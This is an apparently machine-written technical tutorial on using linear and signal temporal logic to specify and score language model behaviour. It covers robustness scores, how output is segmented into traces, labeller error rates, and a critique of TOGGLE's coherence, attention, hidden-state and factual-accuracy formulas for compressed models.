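# Temporal-logic specification and robustness checking of language model behaviour

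## Temporal logic, signals and the robustness score

Temporal logic is a formal language for describing what is true over a sequence, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". An engineer can use it to turn a requirement like "whenever a request arrives, a reply eventually follows" into a formula that a computer can check. Computer scientists have applied it to programs since the late 1970s, and engineers use it to state safety requirements for robots and vehicles. Its use on language models is recent, and the literature is small. *TOGGLE* (Khalil and Hoque, 2025) uses temporal logic to guide the compression of language models, and *Confidence over Time* (Mao, Venkat and colleagues, 2026) uses it to describe how a model's confidence changes as it works through a problem.

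A researcher records what a model does during one run as a trace, with one observation per step. If the observations are real numbers, the trace is called a signal. The researcher writes the required behaviour as a formula, called the specification, and a program checks whether the trace satisfies it. With signal temporal logic, the program also computes a robustness score, which is the margin by which the trace passed or failed.

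The methods above check recorded runs, so a specification that holds on a thousand recorded outputs can still fail on the next one. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) distinguishes this monitoring from full verification, which covers every behaviour a system could produce.

### What a language model computes at each step

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens generated so far. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. The software picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

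Before the model outputs the distribution, each layer computes a hidden state for every token position. A hidden state is a long vector of numbers that encodes what the layers up to that point have extracted from the text. Most current models are transformers, which also compute attention maps. An attention map is a table of weights with one row per token, and each row shows how much the computation at that position draws on each earlier position.

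An output of 300 tokens yields 300 next-token distributions, along with hidden states and attention weights for each position. Any rule that reduces these to one number per step produces a signal. Mao and colleagues, for instance, cut a response into segments and average the token probabilities in each.

### Linear temporal logic

Pnueli (1977) applied temporal logic to software verification in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*. The classical approach to program correctness assumed that a program starts, computes and halts, so proofs related its final output to its input. Pnueli pointed out that this approach leaves out operating systems, for which halting is a fault. Their correctness depends on how they behave over time, such as whether they keep answering requests.

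He concentrated on two kinds of requirement. An invariance is a property that holds throughout a run. An eventuality links two situations: whenever one arises, the other follows sooner or later. For these he used two operators. G p means that p is true from now on, and F p means that p is true now or at some later point. Combining them gives requirements such as:

- G(p → F q): whenever p is true, q is true then or later.
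- G(p → G q): whenever p is true, q stays true from then on.

Modern linear temporal logic (LTL) also has "next" (X p, meaning p is true at the following step) and "until" (p U q, meaning q becomes true at some point and p is true up to then). Lowercase letters stand for propositions, each true or false at each step. If c stands for "this sentence contradicts an earlier one", then G ¬c requires that a text never contradict itself. LTL doesn't define how to decide whether c is true, so someone still has to judge that for each sentence.

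The standard meaning of LTL assumes infinite traces (Nenzi, 2019, *Cyber-Physical Systems*, lecture slides). Recorded texts are finite, so "always" has to mean "at every step up to the last recorded one", and "eventually" has to mean "by the last recorded step".

### Why engineers added numbers and time windows

Donzé and Maler name three features of the LTL framework that suit digital programs better than physical systems: time is a sequence of steps with no measured distance between them, states come from a discrete set, and checking a formula gives a yes-or-no answer.

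Pnueli deliberately did not address how quickly a system responds, such as whether it takes 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds. LTL can count steps, but the formulas are clumsy. Nenzi gives the example of a forecast that the temperature will stay between 60 and 75 degrees for the next three days. In LTL, this requires three copies of the condition, preceded by one, two and three "next" operators. Later logics, such as metric temporal logic, attach a time window to the operator, so a single "always" with a three-day window is enough.

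Maler and Ničković introduced signal temporal logic (STL) in 2004. It keeps the windows and replaces the propositions with inequalities over real-valued signals. One of their own examples comes from electronics. The absolute value of a signal x must always stay below 6; and when a trigger rises, x must within 600 time units drop below 1 in absolute value and remain there for at least 300. Writing F≤600 for "at some point in the next 600 units", this becomes

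G(|x| < 6) ∧ G(trigger rises → F≤600 G≤300 (|x| < 1)).

The nested part specifies a moment within 600 units when 300 units of calm begin. An average of x over the run could not express this.

The answer was still only yes or no. Donzé and Maler observe that for the inequality x ≤ c, a value slightly above c and a value far above it count as the same violation. This is a poor fit for noisy measurements and guessed thresholds. Thresholds for language models are usually guessed, since no known theory implies that a coherence score should stay above 0.65 rather than 0.63.

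### The grammar and the score

An STL formula φ has one of four forms:

φ ::= μ | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂

Here μ is a predicate, a test on one step of the trace. Its general form is f(x) ≥ 0, where f is a real-valued function of the observations. With a single score s and a threshold c, it is usually s ≥ c. The window [a,b] covers the steps from a to b steps after the current one. The remaining operators are abbreviations. "Eventually φ" means "true until φ", "always φ" means "not eventually not φ", and "or" and "implies" are defined from "not" and "and" in the usual way. Some papers write □ for G and ◇ for F.

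Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, had already given metric temporal logic a graded meaning in 2009, and Donzé and Maler restate it for STL in a way that makes the rules easy to see. Write "true" as +1 and "false" as −1. Then "not" is a change of sign, "and" is the smaller of two values and "or" is the larger. "Always" is an "and" over all the steps in a window, so it is a minimum, and "eventually" is by the same reasoning a maximum. The robustness score keeps every one of these rules and changes only the starting values: in place of +1 or −1, a predicate contributes its margin. With ρ(φ, t) for the score of φ at step t:

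| Formula | True at step t when | Robustness score at step t |
|---|---|---|
| s ≥ c | the value at t is at least c | s(t) − c |
| ¬φ | φ is false at t | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | both are true at t | the smaller of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | at least one is true at t | the larger of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| φ₁ → φ₂ | φ₁ is false or φ₂ is true at t | the larger of −ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| G[a,b] φ | φ is true at every step in the window | the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over steps t′ in the window |
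| F[a,b] φ | φ is true at some step in the window | the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over steps t′ in the window |
| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | φ₂ is true at some t′ in the window, and φ₁ is true from t up to t′ | the maximum over t′ in the window of: the smaller of ρ(φ₂, t′) and the minimum of ρ(φ₁, t″) for t″ from t up to t′ |

The score of the whole trace is the score at its first step. The rule for "φ₁ until φ₂" treats each step t′ in the window as a possible moment for φ₂ to take over from φ₁. The score for each t′ is the lowest of φ₂'s score at t′ and φ₁'s scores at the steps leading up to t′. The formula's score is the highest of the scores for all t′ in the window.

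To compute the robustness score, a program first works out the margins of the predicates at every step, then the scores of the smallest sub-formulas at every step, and so on up to the whole formula. This takes only modest computation. *GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025), a formally verified implementation of STL, gives a procedure whose running time grows with the length of the trace multiplied by the size of the formula.

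### A worked example

For example, a five-step response might have coherence scores s of 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.85 and 0.70, and two requirements to meet. The floor requirement, G(s ≥ 0.65), is that the score is always at least 0.65. The recovery requirement, G(s < 0.65 → F≤1 (s ≥ 0.80)), is that whenever the score falls below 0.65, it returns to at least 0.80 within one step.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
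|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score s | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Margin of s ≥ 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Margin of s ≥ 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| F≤1 (s ≥ 0.80) | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| s < 0.65 → F≤1 (s ≥ 0.80) | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The robustness score for the floor requirement is the minimum of the second row, −0.05, so the trace violates the requirement. Step 3 alone causes the violation. For the recovery requirement, each entry in the bottom row is the larger of the margin above 0.65 and the "eventually" score. The minimum of that row is +0.05, so the trace satisfies the requirement. Steps 3 and 5 tie for this minimum. After the dip at step 3, the signal climbs back to 0.05 above the required level, and at step 5 it is 0.05 above the level that would have triggered the requirement.

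The mean of the five scores is 0.77, well above 0.65. The mean does not depend on the order of the scores, and neither does the floor score of −0.05, because a bare "always" over one predicate is just a minimum. Order matters when a formula relates one step to another. If the same scores are sorted in descending order (0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60), the robustness score for the recovery requirement drops from +0.05 to −0.05, because the dip now comes last and nothing follows it.

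That result depends on how the checker treats the end of the trace. At the last step, the window for "within one step" extends past the recorded samples. Chevallier and colleagues cut the window off at the last sample, and the numbers above follow the same rule. A shorter window makes "eventually" harder to satisfy and "always" easier, because there are fewer steps to check. A text that stops just after a dip therefore fails the recovery requirement, although one more sentence might have satisfied it.

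The robustness score of an "until" formula depends on whether the first condition must still hold at the step where the second becomes true. Suppose the requirement is that the score stays at 0.75 or more until it drops to 0.65 or less, and the drop comes at step 3. The trace's robustness score is +0.05 if the first condition has to hold only before that step, and −0.15 if it has to hold at step 3 as well. Donzé and Maler exclude the moment of the change from their definition of the robustness score but include it in their true-or-false definition. This makes no difference for a continuous signal, but it can reverse the verdict for one that jumps from sentence to sentence. Chevallier and colleagues include the moment. They also require the first condition only from the start of the window, whereas Donzé and Maler require it from the present step. Anyone who reports a robustness score for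 an "until" formula should state which definition they used.

### What the sign, the size and a zero mean

A trace satisfies the specification if its score is positive and violates it if the score is negative. Chevallier and colleagues call this property soundness, and the proof is by induction on the structure of the formula.

The sources disagree about what a score of exactly zero means. Donzé and Maler count it as satisfied. *VernaCopter* (2024), which describes a robot motion planner that uses STL specifications, counts a trace as satisfying a formula only if the score is above zero. Chevallier and colleagues treat zero as inconclusive, and they have the better argument. When φ scores zero, so does ¬φ, but exactly one of them is true, so any rule that gives every zero the same verdict is wrong about one of them. Zero scores arise easily. For example, "always at least 0.60" scores exactly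 zero on the five-step trace, where it is true as worded but would be false if "at least" were changed to "more than".

A theorem by Donzé and Maler guarantees that the verdict stays the same if, at every step, each quantity the predicates test changes by less than the size of the score. In the example, changes smaller than 0.05 at every step cannot make the recovery requirement fail or the floor requirement pass.

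The score guarantees that no smaller disturbance changes the verdict, but a larger one does not necessarily change it. For example, the formula "s is at least 0.65 or s is below 0.65" is always true, yet at s = 0.70 its score is only 0.05. The score can therefore greatly underestimate the distance to a change of verdict, but it never overestimates it. It also measures the margin in values, not in time, so an event that barely meets its deadline can score as well as an early one. Donzé and Maler define a separate time robustness to measure the margin in time.

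### Two meanings of "robustness"

In machine learning, a model is usually called "robust" if its behaviour holds up when someone alters its input, for example by rewording a question or adding a typing error. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) uses the word this way. It takes facts with a start and an end date, such as Barack Obama's presidency from 20 January 2009 to 20 January 2017, and puts different dates or periods in front of the statement. A context is correct if its period falls inside the term and incorrect if it falls wholly outside. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the model prefers the correct context to the incorrect one, and the model counts as robust on a fact only if it wins every comparison.

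A robustness score in the STL sense is computed from one trace and one formula, without altering the model's inputs. The small changes in Donzé and Maler's theorem are changes to the recorded signal, not to the prompt. The score therefore does not measure whether a model behaves consistently when the prompt is reworded. A model may produce a trace with a wide positive margin, then one that fails badly after a light rewording. Another model may give the same incoherent answer to every rewording, so its behaviour is stable but its robustness score is negative each time.

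*Factual Knowledge in Language Models* also differs in its subject. It tests how models handle dates, whereas temporal logic is used here to judge models' output, not to test whether they can reason about time.

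## Turning model output into a trace

One recorded output can yield many traces. Before writing a formula, a researcher decides what counts as one step, what to measure at each step, and whether to include a comparison with a second model. Any of these decisions can change whether the trace satisfies the formula, even when the text and the formula stay the same.

### One passage, two traces

Suppose a model writes this invented description:

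1. The museum opens at nine every day.
2. Its oldest painting dates from 1642.
3. Most visitors come for the clocks.
4. The museum is closed on Mondays.
5. Early visitors often wait outside until ten.

The requirement is that no sentence contradicts an earlier one. To measure this kind of consistency in step-by-step reasoning, Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, used a classifier that estimates the probability that two pieces of text contradict each other. For the museum passage, let the score s of a sentence be 1 minus its highest contradiction probability against any earlier sentence, and let c again stand for "this sentence contradicts an earlier one". With invented probabilities, the traces are:

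| Sentence | Highest contradiction probability | Score s | Proposition c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (no earlier sentence) | 1.00 | false |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.98 | false |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.97 | false |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.08 | true |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | false |

The s column is a signal, so it suits STL, and the c column suits LTL. Sentence 4 violates the requirement on both traces, making G ¬c false and giving G(s ≥ 0.5) a robustness score of 0.08 − 0.50 = −0.42. Without sentence 4, both traces would pass, but only the signal would show that sentence 5 passes by just 0.05.

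Golovneva and colleagues' self-consistency score has the same form, although they don't use temporal logic. It is 1 minus the highest contradiction probability over all pairs of steps, which equals the minimum of s. They use the highest probability because, in their view, a contradiction anywhere in a chain of reasoning signals that the whole argument has failed.

### The time axis

Khalil and Hoque treat each token as a step. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) applies LTL to the behaviour of AI systems and suggests sentences as a possible unit. Mao and colleagues use segments of a reasoning text. In a conversation, a step can be a whole turn. For agents that act through other programs, *AgentLTL* (2026) makes each tool call a step and records the tool's name, arguments, result and position. This trace omits anything the agent writes between calls.

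The choice of unit can leave a requirement with nothing to check. If the museum passage is a single dialogue turn, there is no earlier turn for it to contradict, so s is 1.00 and the robustness score rises from −0.42 to +0.50. Tokens are too small a unit, because a contradiction holds between statements and a single token rarely makes a statement.

Averaging within longer steps also changes the score. If the first three sentences form one step and the last two another, s averages about 0.98 and 0.32, and the score is about −0.19. With all five sentences in one step, the average is about 0.72 and the score is +0.22. Merging steps by averaging can raise the score of "always at least" but never lower it, because the average of a group is never below its minimum. It can lower the score of "eventually at least" but never raise it.

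Longer steps make a check stricter if a step counts as correct only when everything in it is correct. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how long models can carry out a simple task without mistakes, measuring accuracy both per step and per turn, where a turn may contain several steps. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a turn of ten steps is right only about 90% of the time. The same model would then meet a 95% accuracy threshold per step but miss it per turn.

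Time windows need restating when the segmentation changes, since "within one step" may mean by the next word or by the next reply. A robustness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the text was segmented. Golovneva and colleagues define some of their scores both per token and per reasoning step, but the token versions also use different representations of the text, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of segmentation.

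### Internal quantities and scores read off the text

Khalil and Hoque build their traces by recording, at each token, a vector of numbers derived from the next-token distribution, the hidden state or the attention maps. This requires access to the model's weights, or at least to software that exposes these quantities. These measurements don't require a judge, but they relate only indirectly to the requirement. A model can give a false statement a high probability, and an attention map doesn't establish that the text used an earlier fact correctly.

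Scores computed from the text require only the transcript, and a researcher can choose one that matches the requirement more closely, such as a contradiction score for consistency. However, the scorer's mistakes enter the trace. Even a score based on token probabilities may not measure the confidence of the model that wrote the text. Golovneva and colleagues, for example, use token probabilities from GPT-2 Large to measure how predictable a chain of reasoning is, whichever model wrote it.

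Either kind of observation can be absolute or relative. The museum scores are absolute because they depend on one text alone. Khalil and Hoque compare a compressed model with its uncompressed original at every step, so their specifications are reference-relative. This suits compression, where the aim is to preserve existing behaviour. But if the original contradicts itself about Mondays, a compressed copy that reproduces the contradiction exactly gets the best possible score.

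### Same prefix or own text

Comparing two models at step t makes sense only if step t means the same thing for both. Researchers usually ensure this by giving both models the same prefix (the prompt and all preceding tokens) at every step. They then record how far the two next-token distributions differ. The next token comes from a fixed text, so neither model's predictions affect the next step. In ordinary use, each model continues from the tokens it has generated.

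In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) compare a quantized model with the original on the same prefix because, once the two pick different tokens, nobody can separate the effect of compression from the effect of the changed context. Quantization compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. The original Qwen3-8B answered 15 prompts, and a copy with about 5.7 bits per weight instead of 16 then received those answers token by token. The copy ranked a different token highest at 124 of 6,531 positions, or 1.9%.

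A same-prefix trace can also show where two models differ. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compared a 3-bit version of a model with the original on mathematics problems. The two diverged most at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", where a line of reasoning can change direction.

Helcig and colleagues also conclude that quantization errors do not compound over longer sequences, because the 124 differences are spread roughly evenly over the answers. Their test can't support this conclusion, because the procedure restores the original's token after every difference, so no error can affect the later text. The even spread suggests only that the copy does not get worse at predicting the original's text as that text grows. If the copy wrote its own text and departed from the original independently at 1.9% of tokens, half its answers would differ from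 the original's within about 36 tokens.

Output that differs from the original model's is not necessarily worse. In a separate test, Helcig and colleagues let the original and the compressed copy write their own solutions to 1,319 school mathematics problems, three times each. Accuracy was 94.1% for the original and 93.8% for the copy. This free-running test is the evidence that mild compression did little harm on these problems.

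With stronger compression, the two methods can give very different pictures. *Precision on Demand* (2026) found that a small model running at low precision first departed from its high-precision version at a median index of 2 tokens over 150 problems. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, examined what happens later in the text. They compressed Qwen3-0.6B to 2.79 bits per weight, trained it to match a full-precision model on fixed texts, and then let it solve 200 problems from each of two mathematics sets:

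| | Original | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Ran out of tokens, shorter problems (GSM8K) | 5% | 32% |
| Ended in repeated phrases, shorter problems | 2% | 30% |
| Ran out of tokens, longer problems (MATH-500) | 27% | 95% |
| Ended in repeated phrases, longer problems | 12% | 70% |

The two models finished their answers at similar rates for the first few dozen tokens and diverged only afterwards. The longer problems are also harder, so length may not explain all of the difference between the two sets. A second round of training gives better evidence. Chen and colleagues had the compressed model write its own solutions, then trained it on a full-precision model's feedback on each token. On the longer problems, the share of answers ending in repetition fell from 70% to 17%, and accuracy rose from 10.4% to 24.2%, compared with 27.2% for the original model. This training also rewarded correct answers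 and used a larger model as the teacher, so the change of prefix may not explain the whole gain.

Two other studies support the idea that errors build on each other. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) examined an image-and-text model trained to imitate a larger one. The study summed the divergence between the two models over an answer, once with the correct preceding text and once with the smaller model's own. The gap between the sums widened as answers grew longer.

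Sinha and colleagues tested the mechanism by having models keep a running sum of numbers they looked up in a list, and altering the record of the models' earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even with an error-free record, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone also reduced accuracy. Earlier mistakes affected larger models too, but not models that reason at length before answering.

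There is an arrangement between the two methods. Let D be any measure of the difference between two distributions, x the prompt, and P and Q the next-token distributions of the original and the compressed model. With a fixed text y, the observation at step t is

D(P(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), Q(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)).

If the compressed model first writes its own text ŷ, the observation becomes

D(P(· | x, ŷ₁…ŷₜ₋₁), Q(· | x, ŷ₁…ŷₜ₋₁)).

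The models still share a prefix, so each step remains comparable, but the prefix now contains the compressed model's earlier mistakes. Chen and colleagues use this setup for their second round of training, and it would work equally well for building a trace. The text itself would still need to be checked, because the original model might also continue a loop once the prefix contains one.

Khalil and Hoque give the original and compressed models the same prefix, which they describe as the tokens generated so far, but do not specify which model generates them. If the original model generates them, or if they come from a dataset, the compressed model could get a positive robustness score and still fall into a loop when it generates text on its own.

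### Labelling functions and their errors

A true-or-false trace depends on a labelling function. Alamdari and colleagues define this as a mapping from the inputs and outputs so far to the set of propositions that are true now. The current label often depends on the history. For example, the label for sentence 4 of the museum passage depends on sentence 1. A fixed rule, a classifier, a person or another language model can do the labelling.

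Alamdari and colleagues prove that when their checker reports a violation, no continuation of the run could satisfy the formula. The proof assumes that the labelling function never assigns a wrong proposition or omits a relevant one. They also measured how closely six language models meet this assumption when labelling logs of agents acting in three simulated environments, using fixed rules to supply the correct labels. The last column below is a calculation from their figures that assumes independent errors.

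| Environment | Agents' task | Labelling accuracy | Chance that 20 labels are all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPC-Trucks | delivering packages | 0.77–0.79 | under 1% |
| TextWorld | cooking a meal | 0.87–0.99 | 6–82% |
| ScienceWorld | using a thermometer | 0.98–0.99 | 67–82% |

Alamdari and colleagues describe language models as very effective labellers, which fits the ScienceWorld figures much better than those for IPC-Trucks. A larger model did not help on IPC-Trucks, where Qwen-7B scored 0.77 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.78. The labellers date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better. But the accuracies were measured on logs of short actions in simulated worlds, where a rule can compute the right label. They do not cover requirements for which no such rule exists, such as "warmly greet the customer", one of the paper's examples.

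A labeller with high accuracy per label can still produce traces that contain errors. Suppose it labels one proposition per turn, is right with probability p each time, and makes independent errors. It then labels all t turns correctly with probability pᵗ. At 95% accuracy, it gets every label right in only 36% of 20-turn conversations (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). With three propositions per turn, the figure falls to about 5%. To get all 20 labels right in 95% of conversations, the labeller would need an accuracy of about 99.7%.

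How often a wrong label leads to a wrong verdict depends on the formula. Suppose the formula is "no turn contradicts an earlier one" and the labeller errs 5% of the time in both directions. In a 20-turn conversation without contradictions, a single false alarm makes the checker report a violation, which happens 64% of the time. If the conversation contains exactly one real contradiction, the checker reports a violation 98% of the time.

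Real errors are probably not independent. A labeller that misreads a fact early may repeat the mistake whenever the fact comes up again. Errors then cluster in fewer conversations, so more than 36% of traces may be entirely correct. But running the same labeller again is unlikely to expose the mistakes in the rest.

By Donzé and Maler's theorem, a verdict based on a signal can withstand some error in the scores. In the museum passage, the score for sentence 4 could be wrong by 0.40 and the passage would still fail, whereas one wrong label for that sentence on the true-or-false trace would reverse the verdict.

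## Coherence, long-range dependency and factual consistency as formulas

Khalil and Hoque state four requirements for a compressed language model as STL formulas. The formulas measure how closely the compressed model agrees with the uncompressed original, although their names suggest qualities of good writing.

| Property | Quantity compared at each step | Predicate | Score of an identical copy |
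|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential coherence | Next-token distributions | Jensen-Shannon divergence at most 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Long-range dependency | Attention map of every layer | Cosine similarity at least 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Contextual consistency | Hidden states | Cosine similarity at least 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Factual accuracy | Probability of the correct token | At least 0.70 times the original's | 0.30 |

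Each formula applies "always" to a single predicate, except the long-range dependency formula, which joins one such formula per layer with "and". None uses "eventually", "until" or "implies", so every score is the smallest margin in the trace, whatever the order of the steps.

All four specifications score a model against a reference, so an identical copy of any model gets the scores in the last column, even if its text is poor. A compressed model that wrote better than its original would lose margin on the first three properties because it would differ from the original.

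Khalil and Hoque set the thresholds to preserve about 70% of the original's behaviour, but that figure doesn't have the same meaning on all four scales. A cosine similarity of 0.70 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees between two vectors, and a ratio of 0.70 is a 30% loss of probability. A divergence of 0.25 measures neither an angle nor a loss of probability.

### Sequential coherence

Khalil and Hoque describe sequential coherence as logical flow and grammatical correctness. Their formula, with Pₜ and Qₜ for the next-token distributions of the original and the compressed model at step t, is

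G(0.25 − JSD(Pₜ, Qₜ) ≥ 0).

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. To compute it, one averages the two distributions to get a midpoint M, measures how far each lies from M, and takes the mean:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(v) log(P(v)/M(v)) + ½ Σ Q(v) log(Q(v)/M(v)),

where the sums run over every token v in the vocabulary. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits and lies between 0 (identical) and 1 (no token in common). Khalil and Hoque do not specify the base, but they allow thresholds up to 1, which suits base 2.

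A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show what the threshold permits:

| Original | Compressed | JSD in bits | Robustness score | Most probable token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.0003 | +0.2497 | changes |
| 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.236 | +0.014 | stays the same |
| 1, 0 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.352 | −0.102 | changes |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.531 | −0.281 | changes |

The score in the first row is almost perfect, yet greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, would now produce a different word. If the two tokens are "is" and "isn't", the sentence reverses its meaning. The original model was nearly undecided between them, so this is hardly a fault in the compressed model, but a high score doesn't mean that the two models will write the same text.

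In the second row, the step passes even though the original model is certain of a token and the compressed model gives 40% of the probability to other tokens. Greedy decoding would still produce the same token, but sampling from the compressed model's probabilities would produce a different one 40% of the time. If this happened at ten successive tokens, the compressed model would reproduce the original's phrase only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰), and the formula would still hold at every step.

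The result in the third row depends on the unstated base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, the same divergence is 0.244, just under the threshold. The compressed model would then pass even though its most likely token differs from the one the original model predicted with certainty.

The fourth row fails, but the failure may be harmless. If the two tokens are "big" and "large", the compressed model has only switched synonyms, and the text flows as well as before. So the formula can reject coherent text, and it accepts incoherent text whenever the original model produces the same incoherence with similar probabilities. The formula is a reasonable test of whether compression has disturbed the model's predictions, but coherence is a relation between parts of a text, and nothing in the formula compares those parts.

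### Long-range dependency

For long-range dependency, Khalil and Hoque compare attention maps, which do relate positions in the text to each other. They flatten each map into one long list of numbers and compute the cosine similarity between the original's list and the compressed model's. Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the lengths of the two vectors. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The formula requires at least 0.70 in every layer at every step:

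⋀ₗ G(cos(Aₗ(t), Bₗ(t)) − 0.70 ≥ 0),

where Aₗ(t) and Bₗ(t) are the two maps for layer l at step t, and ⋀ₗ means "for layer 1 and layer 2 and so on".

Because the calculation multiplies matching entries, large weights count for far more than small ones. A weight of 0.80 in both maps contributes 0.64 to the sum, about 28 times the 0.0225 contributed by a weight of 0.15 in both. This matters because models spread their attention unevenly. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that nearly 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B goes to the first token, which is often a marker with no content. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Each layer of a model contains parallel units called attention heads, each with its own attention map. In Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of one of the models in TOGGLE, 46% of the heads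 give the first token at least 0.8 of their attention on average.

Suppose one row of the original model's attention map has weights of 0.80 on the first token, 0.15 on a fact stated much earlier and 0.05 on a recent word. After compression, the weights are 0.80, 0.00 and 0.20, so this position no longer draws on the distant fact. The two rows still pass comfortably with a cosine similarity of 0.97, although they would clearly fail, at 0.32, if the first token were excluded.

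The other rows of the map dilute the change further. In these models each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so with a shared prefix the rows for old tokens stay the same as the text grows. Only the last row is new, and only that row directly affects the next token. If a map has 100 rows of equal length, and 99 match the original while the last has no overlap with it, the similarity is 0.99. The same kind of error therefore lowers the similarity less the later it occurs.

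A layer also has many heads, and Khalil and Hoque do not explain how they combine them into one map. The choice matters because recalling a distant fact can depend on very few heads. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) introduced the term "retrieval heads" for heads that copy information from the input into the output. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, tracked which heads do this at each token. They hid a short statement in a long document, asked the model for it, and counted a head as retrieving if the token it attended to most was in the hidden statement and was the next token in the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads met this test at an average step, and the set changed from one token to the next. Switching off 20 of the retrieving heads at each step cut accuracy from 100% to zero.

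*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) chose 32 heads in the same model by their attention to passages relevant to a question. Switching these heads off also made the model fail almost completely at finding a hidden statement. Thirty-two heads are about 3% of the total, or one per layer on average. If the maps of a layer's 32 heads are stacked into one list with equal weight, nine heads could move all their attention to other tokens and the similarity would still be 23/32, or 0.72, so the layer would pass.

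A large change in attention need not be harmful. *SEAL* (2025) removed one attention head at a time from LongChat-7B and tested whether the model could find numbers in a long text. Removing a single head sometimes raised or lowered accuracy by about 20% or more.

The large entries matter to how well a model works. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks stop information from different tokens mixing too much, and that larger models need them more. A compressed model that had lost its sinks would probably perform badly, and the formula would detect the loss. But a high similarity over the whole map doesn't establish that the model still uses distant facts. A more specific test would leave out the first token, compare only the newest row, and treat each head separately. Khalil and Hoque do not compare their similarity scores with performance on a recall task. That comparison would show how much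 these weaknesses matter in practice.

### Contextual consistency

Khalil and Hoque introduce contextual consistency as keeping to a topic and a persona across the turns of a dialogue. Their formula compares the two models' hidden states at the same token, written here as e(t) for the original and ê(t) for the compressed model:

G(cos(e(t), ê(t)) − 0.70 ≥ 0).

Nothing here compares a turn with an earlier one, so if the original model changes persona halfway through a dialogue, the dialogue still gets a perfect score as long as the compressed model's hidden states track the original's through the change.

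The threshold of 0.70 is also hard to interpret without knowing how similar unrelated hidden states are. Ethayarajh (2019) measured this in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* by comparing randomly chosen words from different sentences. If hidden states pointed in all directions equally, the average cosine similarity would be 0. The measured average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2 and almost 1 in the last layer. *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022) also found similarities above 0.90 between the tokens of a single sentence in the small and medium versions of GPT-2, but not in the two larger versions. Khalil and Hoque compressed the small version, which has 124 million parameters.

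They do not specify which layer's hidden state they use. If it is the last layer's, a threshold of 0.70 is very easy for GPT-2 to meet, because even the hidden state for a random word in another sentence would usually pass.

A few dimensions of the vector can produce most of this similarity. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) measured how much each dimension contributed to the average similarity between random tokens in models with 768 dimensions. In several of the layers with the highest similarity, three dimensions contributed more than 80% of it. A compressed model could preserve those three and damage many of the others with little effect on the cosine similarity.

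The typical similarity between hidden states varies from model to model, even between the smaller and larger versions of GPT-2. The same threshold can therefore be stricter for one model than for another, and a robustness score of +0.10 on GPT-2 is not directly comparable with +0.10 on Mistral. Ethayarajh corrects for this by subtracting the average similarity of random pairs in the same layer. A similarity of 0.70 then becomes 0.10 if random pairs average 0.60, and 0.50 if they average 0.20.

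### Factual accuracy

The formula for factual accuracy is the only one that uses information from outside the two models, namely the correct token at each step. It divides the probability that the compressed model gives this token by the probability that the original gives it:

G(Q(correct token at t) / P(correct token at t) − 0.70 ≥ 0).

Khalil and Hoque add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The correct token is known, but the formula doesn't require either model to choose it.

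| Original's probability for the correct token | Compressed model's | Ratio | Robustness score | Result with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 0.80 | +0.10 | both almost certainly wrong |
| 40% (best rival 35%) | 29% (best rival 46%) | 0.725 | +0.025 | right answer becomes wrong |
| 99% | 69% | 0.697 | −0.003 | both right |

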